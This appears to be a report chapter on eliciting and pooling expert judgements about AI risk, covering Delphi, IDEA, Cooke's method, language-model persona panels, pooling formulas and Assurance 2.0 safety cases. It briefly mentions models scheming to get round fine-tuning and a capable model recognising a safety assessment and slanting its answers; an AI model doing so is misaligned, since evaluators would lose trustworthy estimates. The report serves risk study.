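A single answer reflects one person's knowledge and idea of "acceptable", even if the question is well worded, so most evaluators will want several. They then need a way to collect the answers without letting one confident speaker decide the result, and a rule for combining them into one number. Risk analysts have worked on both problems since the 1950s. Since 2025, a few research groups have applied the analysts' methods to AI, and some have replaced the human experts with language models.

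### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The Delphi method came out of the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and is now standard in high-stakes fields. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how it works:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and, without consulting the others, writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and why the outliers think as they do.
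3. The experts revise their estimates.
4. The group repeats the second and third steps until the estimates converge.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague and to change their minds without embarrassment. But three rounds usually take three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

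*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on Delphi groups. The groups were more accurate than a simple average of individuals' separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. There was no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

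The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is one way to collect and pool experts' judgements. The experts study the question and answer it privately, discuss one another's answers, and then answer privately again. The facilitator averages the second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think harder, rather than to reach consensus as in a Delphi group.

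IDEA also uses a four-part question to counter overconfidence. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. For an assistant's rate of harmful answers in real use, she might give 0.5%, 0.2%, 1.5% and 80%. She chooses the range first and then says how confident she is in it, which people do better than giving a range that they are 90% sure of. The evidence for IDEA's accuracy includes a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues, in which answers improved after the discussion.

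Neither procedure asks who in the room is any good. Roger Cooke's "classical model" does, by setting the experts a test:

1. The evaluator collects test questions from the experts' own field. The evaluator knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For the test questions and the real ones alike, each expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
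3. The evaluator scores each expert's calibration. With 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle bands and one above the highest. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much.
4. The evaluator also scores how narrow the ranges are, since anybody can be safe by giving enormous ones.
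5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

An expert's weight depends mostly on her calibration. If the true answers to 20 questions fell five in each of her four bands, half of them would lie outside her 90% ranges. Her calibration score would be about 0.0001, and narrow ranges couldn't make up for that.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested performance weights on 33 studies by setting them with some of the test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration on the held-back questions was slightly worse than with equal weights. Weighting sometimes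 makes little difference. In a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, which Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the weighted and unweighted medians for 2050 under high warming were similar, at about 120 mm.

### The Cybench pilot

In March 2025 the risk-research organisation SaferAI published a small trial of IDEA in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The trial examined what a score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, implies about real attacks. Cybench is a set of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string. The benchmark records how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, which gives a rough ranking by difficulty.

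In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company and then tries to install malware. The experts estimated the group's chance of success at one step, making the malware with a language model's help. They did this for each of five puzzles, supposing each time that the puzzle was the hardest one the model could solve. They were also told to assume that the phishing had succeeded and that the attackers had full access to the model. They received a baseline of a 25% chance of success without any model, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

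SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted. Two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two people's responses after confirming in conversation that they had misread the question. The estimates for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people.

The experts worked in two groups, A and B. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The averages below come from their revised estimates.

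| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that models able to solve essentially all of the benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

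That second range is wide because the groups disagreed. On the hardest puzzle, group A's three members said 70%, 70% and 75%, and group B's two members both said 38%. The overall average was 58%, which nobody had given as an estimate. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than the puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Both groups had the same files, so more data of the same kind would not have resolved the disagreement. Discussion may even have increased it. One member of group B wrote that the conversation had persuaded them to care less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. When five people discuss a question in two separate groups, their estimates can end up closer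 to two independent opinions than to five.

The pilot has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt tempted to raise their answer each time. The experts asked how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. They also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or reliably.

Successful malware development is much more clearly defined than "acceptable". The group either gets working malware onto the company's systems or it doesn't, although a few cases are borderline, such as malware that runs for a minute before somebody notices. The pilot therefore estimated the probability of a fairly precise event given a precise condition, and somebody would still have to decide whether a 58% chance of malware is tolerable. An evaluator of "acceptable" can still use the same form of question. Asking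 for a probability at each of five values of the condition produces a curve, as does asking a panel about several harmful-answer rates.

The model scores in the pilot are out of date. In the tests that the researchers cite, most models solved nothing that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes, and with better software around them they became unreliable above 32 minutes. *Section 3*, a web summary of the cyber tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives much higher figures. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them at the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its strongest models.

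So the pilot's top figure, once hypothetical, is now the relevant one, and it may be too low. The experts imagined a model that could just manage Frog WAF and would fail at anything harder. A model with a perfect score could be slightly or vastly better than that, and the curve doesn't extend far enough to distinguish the two cases. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies are building replacements. The testing lab Irregular released one in June 2026 that measures whether a model can run code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. Anyone repeating the pilot would need a benchmark like this, on which the best models still fail some tasks.

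### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI expanded the approach in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a type of attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first set baseline values for a world without AI, using statistics and past incidents, and have an expert review them. A panel of experts then estimates how these values change when attackers have increasingly capable models. The methodology also defines the pilot's loose wording more precisely, so that a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder.

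Before relying on reviewers to catch bad baseline figures, the researchers tested one of them, a cybersecurity expert. They gave him twelve probabilities to check, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The result is reassuring but covers only one reviewer in one field. Other groups could easily repeat the test.

The companion study applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to assess one of these, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and recruited nine (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of ability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. They answered in two rounds, with an online workshop in between. A model of a single attack can take such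 experts up to a month of part-time work.

For the rest of the estimates, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five personas, each with a background, a focus and a way of reasoning. The methodology includes the example of a persona who leads a team that stages mock attacks on large companies. The model analysed the benchmark task, proposed a range, checked for over- or underconfidence and then gave a final figure. It answered in a single round, because a second round had changed little in early trials. One human expert read all the results to catch implausible values.

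In the ransomware scenario, the personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied, so a panel whose estimates of three factors are each half as high gets a total an eighth as high. In some cases, the experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was more than ten times the personas' estimate.

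Nobody knows which panel was more accurate. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure for a world with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they respect their peers' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80, so some experts adjusted sensibly and others hardly at all.

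The personas agreed with one another more than the humans did. Their estimates sometimes fell when the hypothetical model became more capable, which is inconsistent if a model that can do harder tasks can also do all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that the AI of the time made attacks less harmful. The researchers attribute this partly to the personas' reasoning that clumsy tools would hinder attackers. It is also partly an artefact, because the baseline allowed for a small chance of very large losses and the personas often replaced it with a narrower, more symmetrical range, which lowers the average even when the middle doesn't change. The researchers advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

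### Fifty experts from one model

In February 2025, Barrett, Fox and colleagues went further in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a language model for every member of a Delphi panel. They needed probabilities for claims such as the claim that a developer would take its model offline within a day of finding it unsafe. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated 50 experts across 40 roles, including a macroeconomist and a technology futurist. A high randomness setting made their answers vary.

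In each round, every simulated expert gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the fifty answers was below 10 percentage points, the program declared consensus and stopped. Otherwise it showed the experts a summary and collected new answers, for at most five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had varied less from round to round.

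Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had posted after 1 December 2023 and whose outcomes were known. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd and gave less extreme probabilities. The researchers think the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage, because the crowd's forecasts date from just before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's training data ended.

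Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 of 100 questions resolve to yes, a forecaster who says 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which questions will resolve to yes. A panel can similarly improve its calibration by avoiding extreme answers, without knowing more. A Brier score on the same questions would be a better test, since it also rewards forecasters for assigning higher probabilities to the cases that happen than to those that don't.

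A worse problem is that the weights favour steady experts, who may not be accurate. Each expert's weight is one divided by the standard deviation of their answers across rounds. Suppose one simulated expert answers 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 in three rounds, while another reads the others' arguments and moves from 0.40 to 0.60 to 0.70. The first gets about 13 times the weight of the second, although the second may be the only one who learned anything. If an expert gives the same answer every round, the standard deviation is zero and the weight is undefined. Cooke's weights are based on accuracy on questions with known answers, and the Metaculus questions could have been used to measure this.

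Fifty roles are also far fewer than fifty independent opinions. If n assessors are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent assessors. With 50 assessors and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 50 / 25.5, or about two. Adding more assessors hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. Human experts who trained together and read the same papers have correlated errors too, but 50 copies of one model share all their training data.

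Disagreement within the panel might still be a useful warning of error. The simulated experts were more often wrong on questions where they disagreed more (p = 0.053). If disagreement and error were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear by chance in about 5% of such experiments. Barrett and colleagues call it a strong tendency, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05 in a sample of 100 questions. The result is a reason to repeat the test with more questions, but it is too weak to justify trusting a panel because its members agree.

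The panel then assessed eight objections to a published cyber safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% probability of being sound. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that models might scheme to get round fine-tuning, the extra training testers use to bring out hidden abilities. Across ten runs, the answers to each objection had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. A third party could therefore reproduce the numbers, which matters to a regulator. But all ten runs used GPT-4o-mini, so repeating them would not correct a mistake it makes about scheming.

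### Model panels in 2026

Lorenz and Fritz tested five newer models much more thoroughly. In one test, they hid an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed five personas the other agents' scores and asked them to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the estimates for Cybench no longer tracked the true scores (the correlation was −0.22, compared with 0.97 for GPT-5.1 with full information). The models were evidently using knowledge about particular systems instead of finding patterns in the numbers.

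They were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The same researchers asked model panels the SaferAI pilot's questions. On average, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by nearly 13, while the two human groups differed by almost 17. A model panel's estimates can therefore fall well within the range of human opinion, but that doesn't make them accurate, because the human groups disagree too much to serve as a benchmark.

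The experiment also measured what the personas contribute. On the questions from SaferAI's cyber study, different personas running on one model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. A round of feedback reduced the first gap to 0.5 points but the second only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using first-round spread and disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, and warn against reading much into the final spread.

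Model panels are easy to rerun, which helped in one case. Both model panels had put the average ransom far below the human estimates. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the written reasoning showed that four of the five personas in each panel had multiplied the two, although the question concerned only victims who pay. When the researchers fixed the wording and ran the question again, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. SaferAI's pilot had lost two of its seven complete sets of answers to a misreading and couldn't reconvene its panel.

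*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, reports that people with deep knowledge of both AI and a field such as cybersecurity give the most valid estimates but are very scarce. Skilled general forecasters might replace them on some questions, but nobody knows whether they could do so on questions as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Experts simulated by language models are cheap and promising, but it has not been shown that they are well calibrated on such questions. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also circular, and a more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a safety assessment and slant its answers.

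### Two ways to average

Suppose three assessors answer 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add to 1. With equal weights, the result here is 1.8 / 3 = 0.60. SaferAI's studies in effect use this pool, because their simulation picks an expert at random and then draws all values from that expert's answers.

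The main alternative averages the odds by multiplying them together and taking the nth root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then P = O / (1 + O)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 correspond to odds of 9, 1.5 and about 0.43. The product of these odds is about 5.79, and its cube root is about 1.80, which gives a probability of about 0.64.

The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds usually agree closely when nobody is very sure. For the five answers on the pilot's hardest puzzle, the linear pool gives 0.58 and the geometric mean gives 0.59. They differ more when someone is nearly certain. If the first of the three assessors says 0.99 instead of 0.9, the linear pool rises from 0.60 to 0.63, while the geometric mean rises from 0.64 to 0.80. An answer of exactly 0 makes the geometric mean 0 whatever the others answer, unless someone answers 1, in which case it is undefined.

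The right pooling rule depends on what the assessors disagree about. Suppose first that they disagree about where the line lies. All three know that an assistant's harmful-answer rate is 0.5%, and their probabilities of calling it acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the report defines its number as the probability that a randomly drawn assessor says "acceptable", the linear pool follows from that definition. Each person has a one-in-three chance of being drawn, so the answer is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.60. The geometric mean would be a mistake here. For example, if 12 people in a panel of 20 firmly accept the rate and 8 firmly don't, the individual probabilities are all 1 or 0. The linear pool gives 0.60, the share who accept, while the geometric mean gives no usable value.

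Now suppose the assessors disagree over a fact, such as whether the rate in real use is below 0.5%. This has one true answer, and new evidence should move everyone towards it. With the geometric mean, the evaluator gets the same result whether they pool before or after the evidence arrives. If a test result is twice as likely when the rate is below 0.5% as when it isn't, each assessor doubles their odds, and the pooled odds also double, from 1.80 to 3.59, or a probability of 0.78. With the linear pool, the order changes the result. Updating the pooled probability of 0.60 gives 0.75, but updating the three answers and then averaging them gives 0.72. An evaluator using the linear pool could therefore get the figure they prefer by choosing when to pool.

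That is a reason to prefer the geometric mean for facts, but it isn't decisive. If the evaluator suspects that one assessor has misread the question, the linear pool limits the effect of the error, since one wild answer among n can move the pooled probability by at most 1/n. The linear pool also suits a panel split between two incompatible theories, one of which is probably right, as with the pilot's two groups. The evaluator can then assign each theory a probability and average over them. When the two rules give noticeably different answers to a factual question, it makes sense to find the assessor who is causing the gap and ask what he or she knows.

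Neither rule can recover evidence that assessors haven't shared. Suppose two testers both start at 0.5, run independent tests and each arrive at 0.8. Each test multiplied the odds by 4, so someone who saw both results should hold odds of 16 to 1, or about 0.94. Both rules give 0.8, which would be correct if the two had read the same test report instead. This is a good argument for the discussion stage in IDEA, where people can find out whether they relied on the same evidence. It is also another reason for suspicion when fifty copies of one model agree.

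### Asking about the facts and the line separately

An assessor who gives one overall probability that a deployment is acceptable mixes a belief about the system with a standard for judging it. In the invented example below, three assessors think that an assistant's harmful-answer rate is either 0.1% or 1%. The evaluator asks each assessor how probable each rate is, and how probable it is that the deployment is acceptable given that rate. The law of total probability then gives each person's overall probability.

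| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the rate is 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 (odds) |
| Probability of accepting a rate of 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 (linear) |
| Probability of accepting a rate of 1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 (linear) |
| Overall probability of "acceptable" | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ben and Carla both say 0.60 overall, for different reasons. Ben has the same standards as Ana but doubts the test results, so another 20,000 prompts might convince him. Carla believes the results but has stricter standards, which more prompts won't change. An evaluator who had collected only the overall figures would have averaged them to 0.68 without knowing whether to pay for more testing. With the separate answers, the evaluator can see that a test establishing a rate of 0.1% would raise the pooled figure from 0.71 to 0.82, and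 a test establishing a rate of 1% would lower it to 0.25.

Separate questions also let the evaluator weight people differently on each. The evaluator can use Cooke's test questions, which have known answers, to identify who estimates failure rates well, but there are no known answers for what counts as "acceptable". An evaluator could score people on how closely they match past panels, but that would give the most weight to the most conventional members. Giving Carla's standards less weight than Ana's is a decision about whose tolerance for risk counts, and someone with the authority to make that decision should make it openly.

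SaferAI keeps each expert's answers together instead of averaging every factor separately. An expert who expects more attackers may also expect more attempts from each, for the same underlying reason, and separate averages would lose that connection. Keeping answers together makes sense when they are all estimates of facts. A connection between experts' factual estimates and their standards is more often a warning sign. If the people who are most confident in a system's test results are also the most lenient about failures, they may be the people who want to release it. The evaluator should look for this pattern before pooling judgements, and can often avoid it by letting regulators, users or the public set the standard instead of the testers.

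Language models are better suited to the factual half. Evaluators can check some of their estimates against results, as Lorenz and Fritz did with hidden benchmark scores. On the other half, a model can at most predict what the named group will say, because it isn't one of the group's voters. Jackson and colleagues add that officials may reject a model's estimate even if it is as accurate as an expert's, because human judgement has an institutional legitimacy that software lacks. An evaluator who uses models for the factual questions should run at least two from different developers, preferably not including the company whose system is under review, and publish their first-round answers along with the pooled figure.

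## Combining several sub-conditions into one verdict

Whether a deployment is acceptable usually depends on several things. A developer might argue that its model's hacking risk is acceptable because the model is poor at known kinds of attack, and because staff would notice a new kind and switch the model off in time. Each sub-claim has its own evidence E, and so its own probability, P(claim | E). An evaluator must then combine these into one probability for "acceptable", and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the evidence does. For three sub-claims with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, published rules give results from 0.55 to 0.997.

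### Checking the logic before the numbers

Assurance 2.0 is one of the most developed methods. The safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), mainly for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. Barrett and colleagues, who used simulated experts to assign probabilities to doubts about a safety case, later applied the method to AI.

An argument in Assurance 2.0 looks like a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. A leaf claim is one that rests directly on evidence. Barrett and colleagues work with a fragment of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues, expanded with invented details. It concerns attacks of a kind nobody has seen before, which a developer can't test for in advance. The claim is that the company needs at most seven days to detect such an attack and take its model offline. Three leaf claims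 support it:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The company revises its safety case within five days of the detection.
- It takes the model offline within one day of finding that the safety case no longer holds.

The step times of one, five and one add up to seven only if the company wastes no time between the steps. Assurance 2.0 calls such a condition a side-claim, meaning a statement that must be true for the sub-claims to establish the claim above them.

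"Risk creep" can build up within one model as well as over several. A panel might accept each of five hazards that adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a serious accident, but sensibly reject the combined 0.5%. An argument that goes from "each risk is acceptable" to "the risk is acceptable" therefore also needs the claim, which is easy to miss, that the risks are acceptable in combination.

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of the argument. In the fragment, the evidence for a quick shutdown is a successful rehearsal, and one defeater is that staff might not follow the protocol under real pressure. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

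Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, insist on settling these matters before calculating anything:

1. The assessors check that the sub-claims and side-claim, if true, guarantee the claim above.
2. They weigh the evidence for each leaf claim.
3. They look for defeaters and refute them, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt as negligible.
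4. Only then do they give each leaf claim a probability and carry the probabilities up the tree, which is the step this report calls propagation.

They have a good reason for this order. The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and showed that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods used probabilities to check the logic as well as to measure confidence. If an argument leaves out a serious hazard, high confidence about the hazards it does cover doesn't show that the system is safe.

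However, the order causes trouble when the leaf claims are vague. The logical check needs a yes or no for each leaf claim, so someone has to decide whether a claim with a probability of 0.8 or 0.7 counts as true. This means drawing the kind of sharp boundary for leaf claims that the evaluator avoided drawing for "acceptable".

Some engineers avoid probabilities and count defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe counting how many defeaters have been resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 12. Such a count is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the other three doubts are trivial or fatal. Even so, practitioners seem wary of probabilities. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive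 view.

### How far the evidence moves the prior

A high probability for a leaf claim doesn't show that the evidence is any good, because assessors may have believed the claim already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare the probability before and after the evidence. A measure from the economist John Maynard Keynes takes the logarithm of the ratio:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

If an assessor starts with a probability of 0.5 and the evidence raises it to 0.9, the measure is about 0.26 using base-10 logarithms. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm". If she starts at 0.88 and ends at 0.9, the measure is only 0.01, so the test results added almost nothing.

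The statistician I. J. Good used a different measure in wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, an assessor has to estimate how probable the same result would be if the claim were false, which is the step an optimistic developer is most likely to skip. The measure is about 0.95 and 0.09 for the two assessors' starting points above. As Barrett and colleagues point out, Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for either measure, so evaluators have to choose a threshold that suits the system.

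The same approach explains why more of the same testing soon stops helping. When a second piece of evidence E₂ follows a first, E₁, it multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the claim "the filter is good enough" has a probability of 0.70 after one round of tests. A second round with similar prompts would probably go well whether or not the claim is true. If its chance of success is 0.99 when the claim is true and 0.98 overall, success raises the claim's probability only to 0.71. An outside team that invents its own attacks provides a harder test. If the team's chance of failing to break the filter is 0.90 when the claim is true and 0.72 overall, its failure raises the claim's probability from 0.70 to 0.875.

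Assessors also have to distinguish what they measured from what they want to know. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11), but the count covered only planes that survived. It showed where a plane could take damage and still get home, so the armour belonged on the engines. Similarly, a rehearsal shows that staff can shut a model down when they expect to. Assessors need a separate argument to infer that staff would also carry out a costly shutdown that nobody expected.

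Once the evidence has passed this scrutiny, Bloomfield and Rushby set the measures aside and propagate P(C | E) itself.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose a claim C is true when a side-claim W and a sub-claim S are both true. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(W and S) = P(W) × P(S | W)

If W and S are independent, P(S | W) is the same as P(S), and the assessor can multiply the two separate probabilities. With more components, whose probabilities are c₁ to cₙ, the product rule is

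P(C) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby defend the rule even when the sub-claims are not independent. They argue that assessors judge each sub-claim assuming the argument's other claims are true, so the number given for S is "really" P(S | W). An assessor may or may not have done this, but an evaluator can make sure of it by asking, "Supposing that the other claims are true, how probable is this one?"

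The other rule uses doubts, where the doubt about a component is one minus its probability. The claim is in trouble only if at least one component is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(C) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This lower bound holds however the components depend on one another. It is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two components can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum of the doubts is exact when they are independent. If two components each have an independent 0.05 chance of being false, the chance that both are false is 0.0025, so the chance that at least one is false is 0.0975, slightly less than the sum of 0.10.

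Both rules can also be too pessimistic because they treat every component as necessary. In the shutdown fragment, monitoring might take two days instead of one while the revision takes three instead of five. The first leaf claim would then be false, but the company would still meet its seven-day limit.

### The shutdown argument in numbers

Barrett and colleagues gave the three leaf claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6 for detection, 0.9 for revision and 0.8 for shutdown. Each also has a side-claim about its evidence, such as that the rehearsal resembled real conditions. Side-claim probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 reproduce the combined figures that Bloomfield and Rushby later quoted from the study:

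| Step | Leaf claim given its evidence | Side-claim | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the last column gives about 0.2. The six doubts add up to 1.3, so the sum-of-doubts bound is below zero, and Barrett and colleagues round it up to 0. Based on these numbers alone, the probability that all the components are true could be anything from 0, which would mean the company is certain to miss its deadline, to 0.6, the probability of the least likely component.

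Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from an overall probability of 0.95. The fragment has seven components: three leaf claims, their three side-claims and the side-claim about delays. If all seven are equally probable, each has to reach about 0.993 under either rule. Few people could honestly be 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. The fragment is also only a small part of a full safety case, so each component of the complete argument would need an even higher probability.

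A developer can weaken the claim that a deployment poses no unacceptable risk to a claim that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. The weaker claim includes some of the uncertainty, so assessors can be more confident that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this form when the goal is a firm figure for the system's reliability. Murray and colleagues do something similar in their cyber models. They simulate many possible values for each factor and report a distribution of damage, although they admit that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their method too.

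### When one assessor is strict about everything

The gap between the two rules depends on whether the components tend to fail together. If seven components each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all seven are true is at least 0.65, about 0.70 if they are independent, and at most 0.95.

As with the verdicts on "fat" and "bald", the combined verdict depends on how far the panel members' rejections overlap. Suppose a panel of 20 considers seven vague sub-conditions, such as "monitoring is fast enough" and "the filter is reliable enough", and 19 members accept each one. If the same strict member rejects all seven, the other 19 accept everything, and the combined verdict is 0.95. If seven different members each reject one, only 13 accept everything, and it is 0.65. If the rejections are unrelated, about 14 members would accept everything. An evaluator who knows only that 19 of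 the 20 members accepted each sub-condition can't tell which of these cases applies.

The first pattern is quite likely for vague criteria, because a person who sets a low limit for harmful answers will often also want faster monitoring and a better filter. For example, half the assessors might be strict and accept each of three sub-conditions with probability 0.5, while the other half are lenient and accept each with probability 0.9. The average for each sub-condition is 0.7, so the product rule gives a probability of 0.34 that all three are accepted. But a strict assessor accepts all three with probability 0.125 and a lenient one with probability 0.729, so a randomly drawn assessor does so with probability 0.43. The product rule gives too low a figure here even if the verdicts are independent within each half.

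Dependence can instead be negative when assessors have different specialities. A security engineer may reject only the filter and a doctor only the medical advice, which moves the share of the panel that accepts every sub-condition towards the lower bound. In both cases, the solution is to keep each person's answers together, as SaferAI does with its experts, and count how many members accept every sub-condition instead of multiplying the panel's averages.

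Facts can also create dependence. Barrett and colleagues note that one team and one budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a weak team could fail at all three. Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the fragment in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) and judged the product rule exactly right for it, because the steps happen in order and the wording of the later claims already supposes that the earlier ones succeeded. The rule is correct if the assessors gave their figures on that supposition. An assessor who learns that monitoring worked has some reason to think better of the team, and should give a higher figure for shutdown than she would have at the start. If she gave her figures without supposing any earlier success, the product is probably too low.

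### Why a thorough argument can score lower

Under either rule, adding a component with any doubt lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, show how quickly this happens with an example in which every claim has three sub-claims and a side-claim, and everything at the bottom has a probability of 0.99. The product rule gives 0.96 one level up, 0.85 after two levels, just over a half after three, and below a tenth after four. The sum-of-doubts bound is 0 by then.

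A developer could therefore improve its score by deleting part of the argument. Two developers with identical systems would get different scores if one listed more ways the system could fail. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the logical check should catch the deletion, because the remaining sub-claims would no longer guarantee the claim. But that check depends on a reviewer noticing what is missing, which is hard when nobody has a full list of the ways an AI system can fail.

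They also allow assessors to multiply the result at any step by an adjustment factor f. In their example, from the rules for aircraft software, engineers check the most critical code against detailed requirements, and those against general ones. For less critical software, engineers may check the code directly against the general requirements. The longer route has more components, but each step is smaller and easier to justify, so it should produce more confidence. Assessors can reflect this by using a larger f for the well-justified steps.

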